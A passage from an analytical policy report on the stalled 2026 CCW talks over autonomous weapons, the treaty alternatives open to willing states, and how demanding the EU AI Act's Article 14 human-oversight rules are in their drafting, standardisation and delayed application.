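The high demand may even have helped a little. The 2028 deadline matches Schialer's proposal, whereas the United States wanted until the end of 2029 for a first version. That fits the experiments in which negotiators who focused on an ambitious target got better results. This is weak evidence, though, because the American proposal was an opening bid, and American negotiators may always have expected to settle for less time. The objectors also give up little by accepting a deadline for a report if they can block its main recommendation.

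### What failure would have cost each side

A second explanation is that the supporters of negotiations had more to lose than Russia and the United States if the talks collapsed. Russia and the United States would have kept their freedom to develop autonomous weapons, with no treaty in prospect under the convention. The supporters would have lost the expert group, the only place where they were drafting rules with the major military powers. "We cannot leave the table with empty hands," Brazil's ambassador said on the Friday. Stanciuc reports that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

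As in September, the side that feared failure more made most of the concessions. The supporters' concessions secured a drafting mandate, a date and a duty to make a recommendation on legal form, but no commitment on legal force, probably because Russia preferred no agreement to one that pointed towards a treaty. If so, new wording could produce agreement only by removing the treaty, which is roughly what happened between Friday afternoon and 3:30 on Saturday morning.

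The two main objectors seem to have wanted different things. The United States had its own text in mind and was prepared to spend five years on it. Breaking Defense reported that an earlier American declaration on military AI drew on Pentagon policies. Voluntary guidelines of that kind would therefore have required few changes at home while encouraging other armies to adopt American practice. Russia had also said it preferred voluntary guidelines, but it fought over procedure from the first day and offered no comparable plan. The supporters might have reached a deal with Washington more easily than with Moscow, but because decisions required consensus, a deal with Washington alone would not have been enough.

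This explanation fits the sequence of events better than the first, but outsiders cannot confirm it. Russia never had to choose openly between the 2:00 text and a failed conference, because the supporters weakened the text first. Russia might have accepted "negotiate" if Brazil and the others had refused weaker wording. They had good reason not to try this, since misjudging Russia would have ended the process.

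### How much the consensus rule decided

The consensus rule was necessary to the outcome. If a two-thirds vote had been enough and the 98 states had held together, the conference would have opened negotiations over Russia's objection. Consensus prevents binding law when at least one party prefers no treaty and is willing to say so. But it does not rule out binding law by itself, since the parties adopted the ban on blinding lasers in 1995 and the protocol on explosive remnants of war in 2003 under the same practice.

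The rule also constrained the objectors. The United States could not get its mandate for a non-binding text because states that wanted a treaty could veto it. Since one side or the other would have objected to any decision that settled the instrument's legal status, the conference could agree only to leave the question open.

The law of the least ambitious programme explains the silence on legal force well, but it does not explain every part of the mandate. States could also bargain over the time limit, the number of meeting days and the duty to recommend a legal form. A state that wanted only open-ended discussions would not have chosen that duty. It requires the group, in 2028, either to make a recommendation on a binding protocol or to explain why it could not.

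Changing the rule would also sacrifice the involvement of all the major military powers, which many governments value. Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing by the Dutch mission in Geneva, treats the convention's membership as almost as important as its substance because it includes all those powers. The Japanese report similarly argues that a protocol without China, Russia and North Korea would restrain Japan but not its neighbours. Even if a vote had opened negotiations in November, any of those states could still have rejected the result.

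### Legal force and the level of the standard

Russia and the United States seem to have objected more to legal force than to how demanding the standard was. The September report mostly restated existing law, so they should have found a binding version easy to accept if the level of the standard had been the main obstacle. But Russia rejected even Friday's "framework protocol", whose main purpose was to specify and codify existing law, and the United States had asked from the start for a text without legal force.

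The inference has a weakness, because a mandate to negotiate would have left the September text open to change, and many states wanted to strengthen it. The ICRC was asking for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour users cannot predict. The 2:00 draft mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions", which Russia could have read as an invitation to add such bans. Russia may therefore have been worried about a higher standard later rather than the legal force of the existing one.

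That worry can't explain everything, because Russia could still have vetoed any line of the protocol, including any new ban it disliked. But using a veto during negotiations is politically harder than refusing to negotiate at the start. A government that agrees to negotiate and then blocks each prohibition in turn has to keep defending itself in public, and other states could take a nearly finished draft to another forum.

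States also have a good reason to resist a binding restatement of the September elements, even with the same wording, because it would give them less freedom to decide what the words mean. The elements call on states to place appropriate limits on a weapon's targets, duration and area of operation. Suppose an army sends out a drone to search for targets for three weeks. While the elements are only guidance, its defence ministry can say that three weeks is appropriate, and other governments can do little except disagree. Under a binding protocol, they could accuse the state of a breach and ask it to justify itself at every meeting of the parties. Over the years, the other governments' shared interpretation might become difficult to ignore.

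Russia wants each state to choose its own forms and methods of human control, which fits this account. The American emphasis on a text that governments can easily revise fits it too. Making a vague rule legally binding can make it more demanding in practice, so an objector may have had both legal force and the level of the standard in mind.

For states that want a treaty, making a standard less demanding is a poor way to win over a government that mainly objects to being bound. These states accepted deep cuts to the September report to keep every state's support, but the cuts did not make Russia or the United States any more willing to accept legally binding rules in November. Belgium had warned of something similar in March, when it urged delegations not to delete paragraphs in a "consensus spree", according to the women's peace organisation WILPF.

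### A step forward or a delay?

Switzerland's ambassador, Julien Thöni, presided over the conference. The Swiss foreign ministry called the result a significant step forward, as Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026) reported, and argued that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Negotiators told NPR that the deal was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament could still function. After more than ten years of talks, the expert group can now write a whole instrument, and its mandate does not prevent that instrument from becoming a treaty.

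Campaigners were much less impressed by the deal, which one called a "nothing burger". Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had said that states should reject any mandate for less than a protocol as "a meaningless waste of resources". Many campaigners fear that armies will field the weapons faster than diplomats can draft the rules. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, but said that the overwhelming support for negotiations was a strong signal.

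The Swiss defence fairly describes what was possible that night, but it is less convincing about what will happen next. Leaving the legal status open is supposed to let delegates agree on content first, but the expert group worked that way until September and still lost a paragraph because "shall" sounded like treaty language. Delegations that fear a binding result are likely to keep drafting as though the text might bind them. The group must also adopt its report by consensus, so a recommendation for a binding protocol in 2028 will need the consent of both Russia and the United States.

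## Can willing states agree on a higher standard without the objectors?

In November 2026 the supporters of a treaty feared leaving Geneva with nothing because they had no other negotiation to go to. Bargaining theorists call the best result a party can get elsewhere its outside option. A good outside option raises a party's reservation point, because the party can refuse any deal worse than what it would get by leaving.

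Suppose the ambitious states value a weak text that includes every major power at 20, a strict treaty without the objectors at 40, and no agreement at zero. If the strict treaty is not possible, they should accept the weak text. If leaving would produce the strict treaty with probability p and no agreement otherwise, its expected value is 40p, so they should refuse the weak text once p exceeds one half. The option of leaving gives them little bargaining power if few people believe it would produce the strict treaty.

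The objectors may also lose from a strict treaty even as outsiders, for example because their allies would criticise them. If that loss would be 10, they should accept a text that gives them a loss of up to 10p to prevent the treaty. At p = 0.8, the ambitious states need a text worth at least 32 to them, and the objectors need one that gives them a loss of no more than 8. If no text satisfies both, the talks fail and the ambitious states leave. An outside option can therefore improve a consensus text or end the search for one, and both have happened in negotiations over landmines and cluster munitions.

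### Landmines

The CCW's parties revised their protocol on mines in 1995 and 1996. The amended protocol of May 1996 set a minimum standard that armies could meet while still using mines. It required antipersonnel mines to contain enough metal for a detector to find them. Armies also had to fence and monitor their minefields or use mines of which at least 90 per cent would self-destruct within 30 days. Governments could postpone some of these duties for nine years. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States eventually joined.

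Many governments and campaigners wanted a ban on anti-personnel landmines. In October 1996, at the end of a conference in Ottawa, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return in December 1997 to sign one. Austria wrote the early drafts, and negotiators met in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a longer transition, but the other states refused to weaken the text to gain its support. The United States then withdrew its proposals, which helped the others adopt the treaty, according to Blanchard and Goussac's *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI based on confidential interviews with diplomats and campaigners.

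In December, 122 states signed the Ottawa Convention, which bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines. Members have four years to destroy their stockpiles and ten years to clear mined land, though they can ask for more time to clear it. More than 160 states eventually joined, and they have destroyed over 55 million mines. The five major military powers named above stayed out, and Russia alone still had an estimated 26 million mines.

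The treaty's effect on non-members is harder to judge. Open trade in antipersonnel mines had almost ended by the late 1990s, but some governments had suspended exports before the treaty existed. The United States has hardly used the mines since the 1991 Gulf War, which also predates the treaty, but it sent some to Ukraine, a treaty member, in late 2024. Russia has laid them in large numbers in Ukraine since 2022. At least four governments, all non-members, laid new mines between mid-2023 and late 2024 (Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia). The ban changed its members' arsenals much more clearly than the conduct of the governments most willing to use mines.

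The convention has also lost members recently. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its membership, although the convention does not provide for suspension or let a state complete a withdrawal while it is at war. All six cited security concerns, as Blanchard and Goussac note. The five that left all border Russia. Norway does too, and it stayed, so bordering a state not bound by the ban did not make withdrawal inevitable. But the five had accepted a ban that did not bind Russia when they thought a Russian attack unlikely, and they withdrew when the threat grew.

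The five states are outside the ban, but the 1996 protocol, which campaigners had considered a failure, still binds them. They must make their mines detectable and either fence their minefields or use mines that destroy themselves.

### Cluster munitions

Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians for years. Israel's use of them in Lebanon in 2006 increased the pressure for new rules. At the CCW's review conference that November, a group of states asked for a mandate to negotiate but did not get one. Norway then announced that it would host talks for any government that wanted a ban.

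The rival talks soon changed positions in the CCW. In 2007 the United States dropped its opposition to negotiating there, and the parties agreed by consensus to "negotiate a proposal" on cluster munitions. Russia, which refused the verb "negotiate" in 2026, did not block it in 2007, when Norway's process was already under way. The comparison is imperfect, since relations between Russia and the West were much better in 2007 and that mandate did not promise a binding result either. Still, it is the best evidence that an outside option can move objectors on the point that defeated the treaty's supporters last November.

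Norway's group finished first, when 107 states meeting in Dublin in May 2008 adopted a ban on the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of nearly all cluster munitions. Britain had wanted to keep some of its cluster munitions but then supported the text, which helped attract other states with stockpiles. The convention's members, now about 110, have destroyed all the stocks they declared, which came to nearly 1.5 million munitions containing some 179 million small bombs. China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States did not join. Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023.

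The CCW talks continued, and in 2011 they produced a draft protocol that the United States, Russia and China were prepared to accept. It would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. Armies could have kept newer ones that met certain technical conditions, and would have had up to 12 years to stop using those that did not. The United States said the draft would immediately have outlawed more than two million of its munitions. Fifty states, most of them supporters of the 2008 ban, said they could not accept the draft, and the talks ended.

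They already had their strict treaty, so p was in effect 1. They also thought the draft would be worse than no new agreement, because it would permit weapons that an earlier treaty had banned. A government that used newer cluster munitions could then have cited the new treaty in its defence.

One drawback of their refusal was that the United States could still lawfully keep and use its two million munitions, although many were so old that the army would probably have retired them anyway. Another was that when Lithuania left the 2008 convention in March 2025, no weaker protocol on cluster munitions limited what it could buy.

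The weak agreement on landmines came in 1996, a year before the strict one, so governments could accept it without giving up anything they had already won. For cluster munitions, the strict agreement came first, which made the weaker text look like a retreat. States that want both a common minimum on autonomous weapons and a stricter treaty among themselves would probably find it easier to conclude the common minimum first.

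### The General Assembly

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons had begun work in New York well before the 2026 review conference, but they kept it modest. According to Blanchard and Goussac's interviews, they wanted to keep the support of a small group of mostly Western states that regard the CCW as the only proper forum. Many officials valued the New York talks mainly as a way to put pressure on Geneva. But almost everyone agreed that states should not decide on a new process until the expert group's mandate ran out at the end of 2026. This weakened the threat to go elsewhere when supporters most needed it.

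The willing states proceeded cautiously in the UN General Assembly. In December 2024, the Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to create a new forum for discussion, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots: UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). The forum amounted to informal consultations in 2025, according to Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (2024). In its next resolution, adopted by 164 votes to 6 in December 2025, the Assembly asked the CCW's parties to finish their elements "with a view to future negotiations".

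In October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, went further and called for negotiations on "an instrument". Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* puts the number of supporters at 163. Such resolutions are recommendations, and this one left the instrument's legal form open, so a government could vote for it without promising to join a treaty or even to attend talks on one.

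Unlike the CCW, a General Assembly process could start negotiations and adopt a treaty by vote. All 193 UN members could take part, compared with the CCW's 128 parties. It could also cover police use, the spread of the weapons to armed groups and the danger of accidental escalation, which many states consider outside the CCW's remit. Negotiators could start from the expert group's elements and restore the provisions that objectors removed in September.

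Willing states have used the UN General Assembly to adopt a treaty over objections before. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty to regulate the arms trade. Five days later the General Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3. China abstained, but joined the treaty in 2020. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons is less encouraging, because although a conference convened by the General Assembly approved it with 122 votes in favour, no nuclear-armed state has joined. Some of the officials who spoke to Blanchard and Goussac thought its supporters had drafted it in haste, and they were wary of repeating that approach. A few others saw it as an example of how a minority of states can build pressure over time.

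The 163 votes probably overstate the support for a new forum. Automated Decision Research records that the 42 states that endorsed the rolling text in 2025 said they were ready to negotiate "within the CCW". Support can also fall when a resolution addresses a more sensitive question. In November 2025 the First Committee approved a general resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5, but one on AI in the command of nuclear weapons passed by 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

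The United States and Russia have both resisted moving the talks. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that the United States opposed any process parallel to the expert group during the First Committee's debate. Russia argued in 2023 that the first resolution would undermine the CCW, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). Both governments may sincerely prefer a forum with military expertise, but a forum where they cannot block a text would also weaken their position in Geneva. Their resistance therefore suggests that the threat to move there might give other states some leverage if they made it credible.

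Negotiations can also start under the CCW itself. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) points to Article 8 of the convention, under which any party can propose a new protocol in writing. The UN Secretary-General then asks all parties for their views. If at least 65 agree, he must convene a negotiating conference open to every state, and no objector can veto its opening. By August, 66 parties had declared themselves ready to negotiate, one more than necessary.

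Adoption would be harder because the CCW's consensus practice also covers new protocols. The conference could choose to vote instead, but it would probably have to settle the dispute over voting before it could finish a protocol. The General Assembly already has voting rules that everyone accepts.

### Agreements on AI outside the CCW

Governments have already made AI agreements in smaller or more willing groups. These agreements differ in how much they require and in who joined.

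| Agreement | Participants | Kind of standard | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China statement, November 2024 | Two nuclear powers | Narrow minimum, not legally binding | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | The United States and more than 50 others | Broad and voluntary | Senior officials should oversee the most consequential uses; people should be able to switch systems off |
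| Summits on responsible military AI (REAIM), since 2023 | About 60 states in 2024, 35 in 2026 | Broad and voluntary | General principles on human responsibility and control |
| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | European states and others, including the United States as a signatory | Binding but general | "Adequate" oversight suited to the context and risks |

The American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the clearest of the four floors, because letting software order a launch would plainly fall below it. The agreement probably changed little at the time, since neither government was known to be planning such a thing, and its main value is as a barrier to doing so later. It covers only the decision itself, so a president with a few minutes to act could rely entirely on an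 AI system's warning of an attack and still comply. The two governments created no means of checking compliance.

The first version of the American-led declaration, from February 2023, included a similar minimum, that states should keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons. The version that other governments endorsed from that November dropped this commitment, which had been the declaration's most precise one on human oversight. The United States later made a similar commitment with a single rival. Most of the remaining measures are phrased as things states "should" do, such as training operators and testing systems. Blanchard and Goussac describe the meetings that followed as mainly about building capacity among like-minded states. American support for international work on military AI has since weakened. In November 2025, according to the Arms Control Association, the United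 States voted against the general UN resolution on the subject, after supporting its predecessor a year earlier.

The REAIM summits, started by the Netherlands and South Korea, are attracting fewer endorsements. About 60 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in 2024. It committed them only to "engaging in further discussions and to promoting dialogue" on specific measures. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the final document, and the United States and China did not. Modest, voluntary wording was therefore not enough to secure broad participation. Russia was not invited to the first two summits, and several governments told Blanchard and Goussac that they distrusted norms made outside the UN.

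The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from member states, and had not reached that number by the end of 2025. Its parties will be legally bound to ensure adequate oversight of AI systems, but each can decide much of what "adequate" requires and can choose whether to apply the convention's duties directly to private companies. The convention also excludes national defence, so it does not limit autonomous weapons. States found it easier to accept a binding standard that was general and left out the armed forces.

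None of these agreements combines a demanding minimum with broad participation. The precise commitment has two participants, and the texts that attracted dozens of governments contain little that an inspector could check. A stricter agreement may still be possible, since nobody in these four cases put one to a vote among willing states, as the negotiators of the landmine ban did. But the cases suggest that voluntary declarations on military AI have not yet reliably secured the American and Chinese participation their supporters wanted.

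### A treaty without the main developers

The main objection to going ahead without Russia and the United States is that the states with the most advanced weapons would remain free to use them. Many officials told Blanchard and Goussac that a rule would have no real effect without support from states such as China, India, Russia and the United States. Others disagreed, partly because they thought those powers had a poor record of obeying the law of war and should not decide how it develops.

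The objection is strongest for a war between major powers. A treaty among Austria, Brazil and Mexico does almost nothing to prevent an unsupervised Russian or American system from starting or escalating such a war. It may even widen the military gap between members and non-members. States close to Russia have just left a ban on a much simpler weapon for that reason, so few of them are likely to accept one on autonomous drones. The absentees would therefore include smaller countries that feel threatened as well as the major powers.

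It is weaker for other wars. Many armies that might use autonomous weapons will buy them or build them from imported parts, and a treaty could stop its members from acquiring, making or selling the prohibited kinds. That would protect civilians in wars fought by members, even if it had no effect on anyone else. The treaty could also make it harder for non-members to use such weapons alongside allies that have banned them. However, the 2008 convention allows its members to fight alongside states that use cluster munitions, because many of its supporters belong to NATO. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably need a similar clause to attract NATO members, and the clause would reduce the pressure on non-members.

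Public disapproval may also have less effect on autonomous weapons than it did on landmines. A deminer can dig up a mine and show it to a journalist, but wreckage from a drone may not reveal whether a person approved its target, so governments may be able to use a prohibited weapon and deny it. The campaigns against mines and cluster munitions also drew on well-documented injuries to civilians, and some officials told Blanchard and Goussac that rules on autonomous weapons would need a similarly clear and prominent incident. Stop Killer Robots argues that willing states should not wait, because armies are already deploying these weapons in Ukraine.

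On the available evidence, a treaty among willing states could limit the spread of autonomous weapons and give later negotiators a stricter text to build on, but it would do little to protect its members from the weapons of states that refused to join. Narrow agreements between those states, such as the one on nuclear launch decisions, address that danger more directly. Governments can pursue both, and a state that wants a strict treaty loses little if Washington and Beijing also agree on a few tasks that neither will give to machines.

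## Is the EU AI Act's human oversight article a floor or an aspiration?

An EU regulation binds companies directly, so the negotiators of the AI Act did not have to argue about legal force, the issue that divided states in Geneva. They still had to decide how demanding and precise the rules on human oversight should be. Most of Article 14, which sets those rules for high-risk systems, is a hybrid that combines mandatory verbs with words such as "effectively" and "appropriate", which someone has to interpret later. The article also contains one aspiration and one fairly precise floor.

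### The five paragraphs

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the official wording as of 27 July 2026.

| Paragraph | Main requirement | Kind of standard |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | Design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use | Hybrid |
| 14(2) | Oversight "shall aim to prevent or minimise" risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | Aspiration |
| 14(3) | Oversight measures must be "commensurate with" the system's risks, autonomy and context of use | Hybrid |
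| 14(4) | Give overseers five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate" | Hybrid |
| 14(5) | Two people must separately confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it | Floor, with exceptions |

A system that gives people no way to see or influence what it is doing plainly breaches the article's first paragraph. Harder cases depend on whether "effectively" means that a person could step in or that people usually catch the system's errors. Experiments on overseers suggest that the two can be very different.

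The article's second paragraph sets an aim, so a company does not breach it merely because someone comes to harm. But a court could use that aim to decide what "effectively" means.

The proportionality clause in the third paragraph can raise the standard as well as lower it. It gives each system its own floor, a little like the treaties in Gilligan's model that set a separate ceiling for each state. Under the Act, though, the company makes the first assessment of its own floor. It can also build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the customer to carry out, or do both.

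Under the fourth paragraph, the people assigned to oversight must be able to do five things:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar

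The last two abilities come closest to a floor because an inspector can test them by trying to reverse a decision or press the stop button. The first three are about what a person understands. An inspector can check that a manual exists but will find it harder to show that its readers interpret the output correctly. A company might argue that a warning on the screen is enough to keep people aware of automation bias. The qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate" applies to all five abilities, including the last two.

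The fifth paragraph covers remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If each reviewer would wrongly confirm one false match in five, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one in 25. If the second reviewer simply agrees with the first, the rate stays at one in five.

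A large exception to this floor covers systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats the two-person check as disproportionate. A national parliament can therefore remove the check for its own police, who are among the most likely users of such systems.

### One hiring system under two duties

Article 14 of the EU AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) places its duties on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has separate duties under Article 26. It must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The German engineering association VDE, in *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), describes this as a split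 between design and information duties for providers and operational duties for deployers.

Suppose a software company sells a program that scores job applicants, and a retailer uses it to choose 50 people to interview from 2,000 applications. The retailer gives one recruiter an eight-hour day to check the results. If she looks at every application, she has about 14 seconds for each. She could spend nearly ten minutes on each of the 50 that the program recommends, but then nobody would look at the 1,950 rejections.

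| What happens | Software company, Article 14 | Retailer, Article 26 |
|---|---|---|
| The program deletes rejected applications at once, so nobody can restore them | Breach, because nobody can reverse the output | Probably no breach, if the recruiter is qualified and the retailer followed the instructions |
| The recruiter can restore applications, but her manager forbids it | No breach | Breach, because she lacks authority |
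| The retailer never trains her to interpret the scores | No breach, if the company explained them properly | Breach, because she lacks training |
| She has the training and authority, but only 14 seconds per application | Unclear | Unclear |

In the last case, the retailer may have broken the law if "necessary support" includes enough time, but the Act sets no minimum time. It also lets deployers organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. The software company could argue that it can't control how many recruiters its customers employ.

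The provider's instructions could settle whether one day is enough. If they require a recruiter to spend two minutes on each rejected application, the rejections alone would take the retailer 65 hours of work, and one day is clearly too little. A provider can therefore turn the retailer's vague duty into a precise floor, but it has a commercial reason not to, because employers buy such programs to save work.

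### From "fully" to "properly"

The EU began with voluntary ethics guidelines for AI. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal introduction to the Act, explains why the Commission changed course in a February 2020 white paper. Its expert group had pointed out gaps in the law, civil society organisations wanted mandatory obligations, and some companies wanted legal certainty. The last reason has no close equivalent in Geneva. A company that expects to supervise its systems anyway may prefer a binding rule because it then knows what the law requires and its competitors must follow the same rule.

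The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The Council, which represents the member governments, adopted its position in December 2022, and Parliament followed in June 2023. A note to governments before the final round of talks, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), sets the three versions side by side. The main differences in Article 14 were these:

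| | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well overseers must understand the system | "fully" | No adverb | "sufficiently" | "properly" |
| Biometric matches | Two people confirm | Two people confirm separately, with exceptions for police and border authorities | Two people with the necessary competence, training and authority confirm | Combines the Council's and Parliament's changes |
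| Stopping the system | Required | Required | Required, unless it would increase the risks or impair performance | Required, with a safe halt |

France, which held the Council's rotating presidency in early 2022, proposed removing "fully" in a compromise text of 13 January, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). The text also added "proportionate" to the clause that introduces the five abilities. According to its explanation, the changes clarified that the technical requirements fall on the provider and ensured "that they are not too excessive, depending on the circumstances". The explanation does not name the governments that wanted the changes.

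Taken literally, "fully understand" would have been an impossible standard for many systems, because even their developers cannot fully explain how a large machine-learning model reaches its results. An authority would have had to ban such systems or ignore the word "fully". "Properly" is a lower but more usable standard, since an inspector can at least ask whether an overseer knows when the system tends to go wrong. The 2021 proposal also required that overseers be able to detect and address anomalies "as soon as possible". The negotiators cut that phrase from the final text, a change that is harder to defend.

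In *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2022), the law firm Wilson Sonsini called the Council's position broadly more business-friendly than the Commission's. That is true of the wording on understanding, but the Council tightened other rules. It added "separately" to the two-person check, and its version of what became Article 26 required deployers to assign competent, trained people with authority. Parliament was not always stricter. Its exception to the stop function would have weakened one of the article's most testable requirements, and the final proportionality clause resembles one of its amendments.

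The two-person check was still in dispute in November 2023. Spain, which then held the presidency, proposed keeping almost all of the Council's exceptions for law enforcement, including the one in Article 14, so that the police could go on using AI in "their vital work". It also asked governments to accept a light version of Parliament's proposed fundamental rights impact assessment, which would be a new duty for deployers. It considered some form of this assessment necessary for an overall deal and noted that it was closely linked to the police exceptions.

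Both ended up in the final Act. Parliament accepted a weaker floor for biometric identification in a package that gave it something else it wanted. An expert group that negotiates only about autonomous weapons has fewer chances to make such trades.

### The real negotiation moves to the standards bodies

EU product laws since 1985 have usually contained only essential requirements and left the technical details to European standards bodies. For the AI Act, the Commission asked two of them, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. A company that follows a standard gets the presumption of conformity only after the Commission has approved the standard and published its reference in the EU's Official Journal. Companies may choose another method, but they must then argue for themselves that it is good enough. The standard therefore gives "appropriate" a practical meaning, much as the reference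 to professional standards did for "good care" in van der Burg's example from Dutch medical law.

In February 2026 VDE expected a broader standard, EN 18229-1, to cover human oversight, but by August oversight had its own draft, prEN 18229-3. The German standards body DIN published the draft on 7 August and accepted comments until 7 October.

According to its contents list, the draft of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of oversight measure: retrospective review, where a person checks what the system has already done; alert-triggered intervention, where a person steps in when the system raises an alarm; and continuous monitoring, where a person watches throughout. The draft also covers how quickly people need to react and what to do when they are overloaded or when real-time intervention is technically infeasible.

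The choice among these measures would largely determine what Article 14 means in practice for the hiring program. Under retrospective review, the recruiter might check a sample of rejections at the end of the month, when other people already have the jobs. Under alert-triggered intervention, she might see only applications that score close to the cut-off. Continuous monitoring would need far more staff. A standard that required only the monthly sample would set a low floor and would be hard to reconcile with the duty to allow effective oversight while the system is in use.

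The draft is more detailed than the Act on some points. Article 14 requires only that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, while the draft has a section on testing for it. Separate sections set functional requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for bringing the system to a safe state. For biometric identification, the draft covers ways to keep reviewers independent and prevent the use of unreviewed matches. The draft's final strictness will depend on its verbs and thresholds, which the committee can still change before its final vote.

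The standard will help much less with the retailer's duties. The Commission's request to the standards bodies covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43, but not Article 26. According to the Commission's reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry, a standard's requirements must also concern the product's design and properties, rather than a company's competence or resources, for the standard to be approved. Other criteria in the reply favour precise floors, because a standard must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests must be reproducible.

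Critics worry about who writes these rules. In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined the committee responsible, JTC 21. Euronews (2025) reported that 54 of the committee's 143 members represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55 per cent. Only 9 per cent came from civil society. In a reply to Corporate Europe Observatory that January, the European Commission (2025) accepted that industry had a majority but said the committee had more than 200 registered experts.

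The Commission later gave the Ombudsman a different count, from a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. The two counts are hard to compare because some of the consultants whom the campaigners grouped with companies may have called themselves independent, and those who answered a questionnaire about inclusiveness may not be typical of the committee. The Commission also told the Ombudsman that it had no official statistics.

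The Commission describes standardisation as "market driven and consensus-based", so a persistent minority can have more influence than its share of seats suggests. Companies can also gain influence by assigning engineers to the work for years. Consumer groups and trade unions receive EU money to take part, and a trade union body leads the committee's group on inclusiveness, but according to the Commission they still struggle with the cost and length of the process. Commission officials attend as non-voting observers and can advise the drafters. The Commission can refuse to approve the finished standard, and member states and Parliament can formally object to it after publication.

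Outsiders can see less of this negotiation than they could of the talks in Geneva. The committee does not publish its minutes, and under its code of conduct, participants who use information from outside the official minutes may not disclose one another's affiliations without consent. Even the draft oversight standard costs at least €105.20 from DIN. The Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public must have access to finished harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The European Ombudsman has pointed out that the ruling did not settle whether this also applies to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that she asked the Commission for more openness on 27 November 2026.

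### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026. Companies risked having to follow Article 14 before anyone had agreed how to do so. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI.

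Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, according to the Council of the EU (2026), and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June. Officials published the law on 24 July, as Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026) notes, only nine days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It took effect on 27 July. The new dates are:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
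|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14. Its main change for human oversight was the delay, which is 16 months for the retailer and its software supplier. It also eased requirements for some businesses and banned further AI practices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

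The Commission originally wanted the rules to start once standards and other support were available, with the two new dates as the latest possible ones. The final law fixes the dates, so a late standard can no longer postpone the rules. This removes one reason a company that dislikes the rules might have for wanting slow drafting. Lawmakers could still grant another delay, and because they have already granted one, they may find it harder to convince companies that they won't.

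As of December 2026, neither Article 14 nor the oversight duties in Article 26 apply to any high-risk system. The committee has finished one standard, on quality management, which came out in October. Its standard on human oversight is still a draft. The Act also generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. If the hiring program goes on sale in 2027 and its design doesn't change significantly, its supplier may never have to comply with Article 14.

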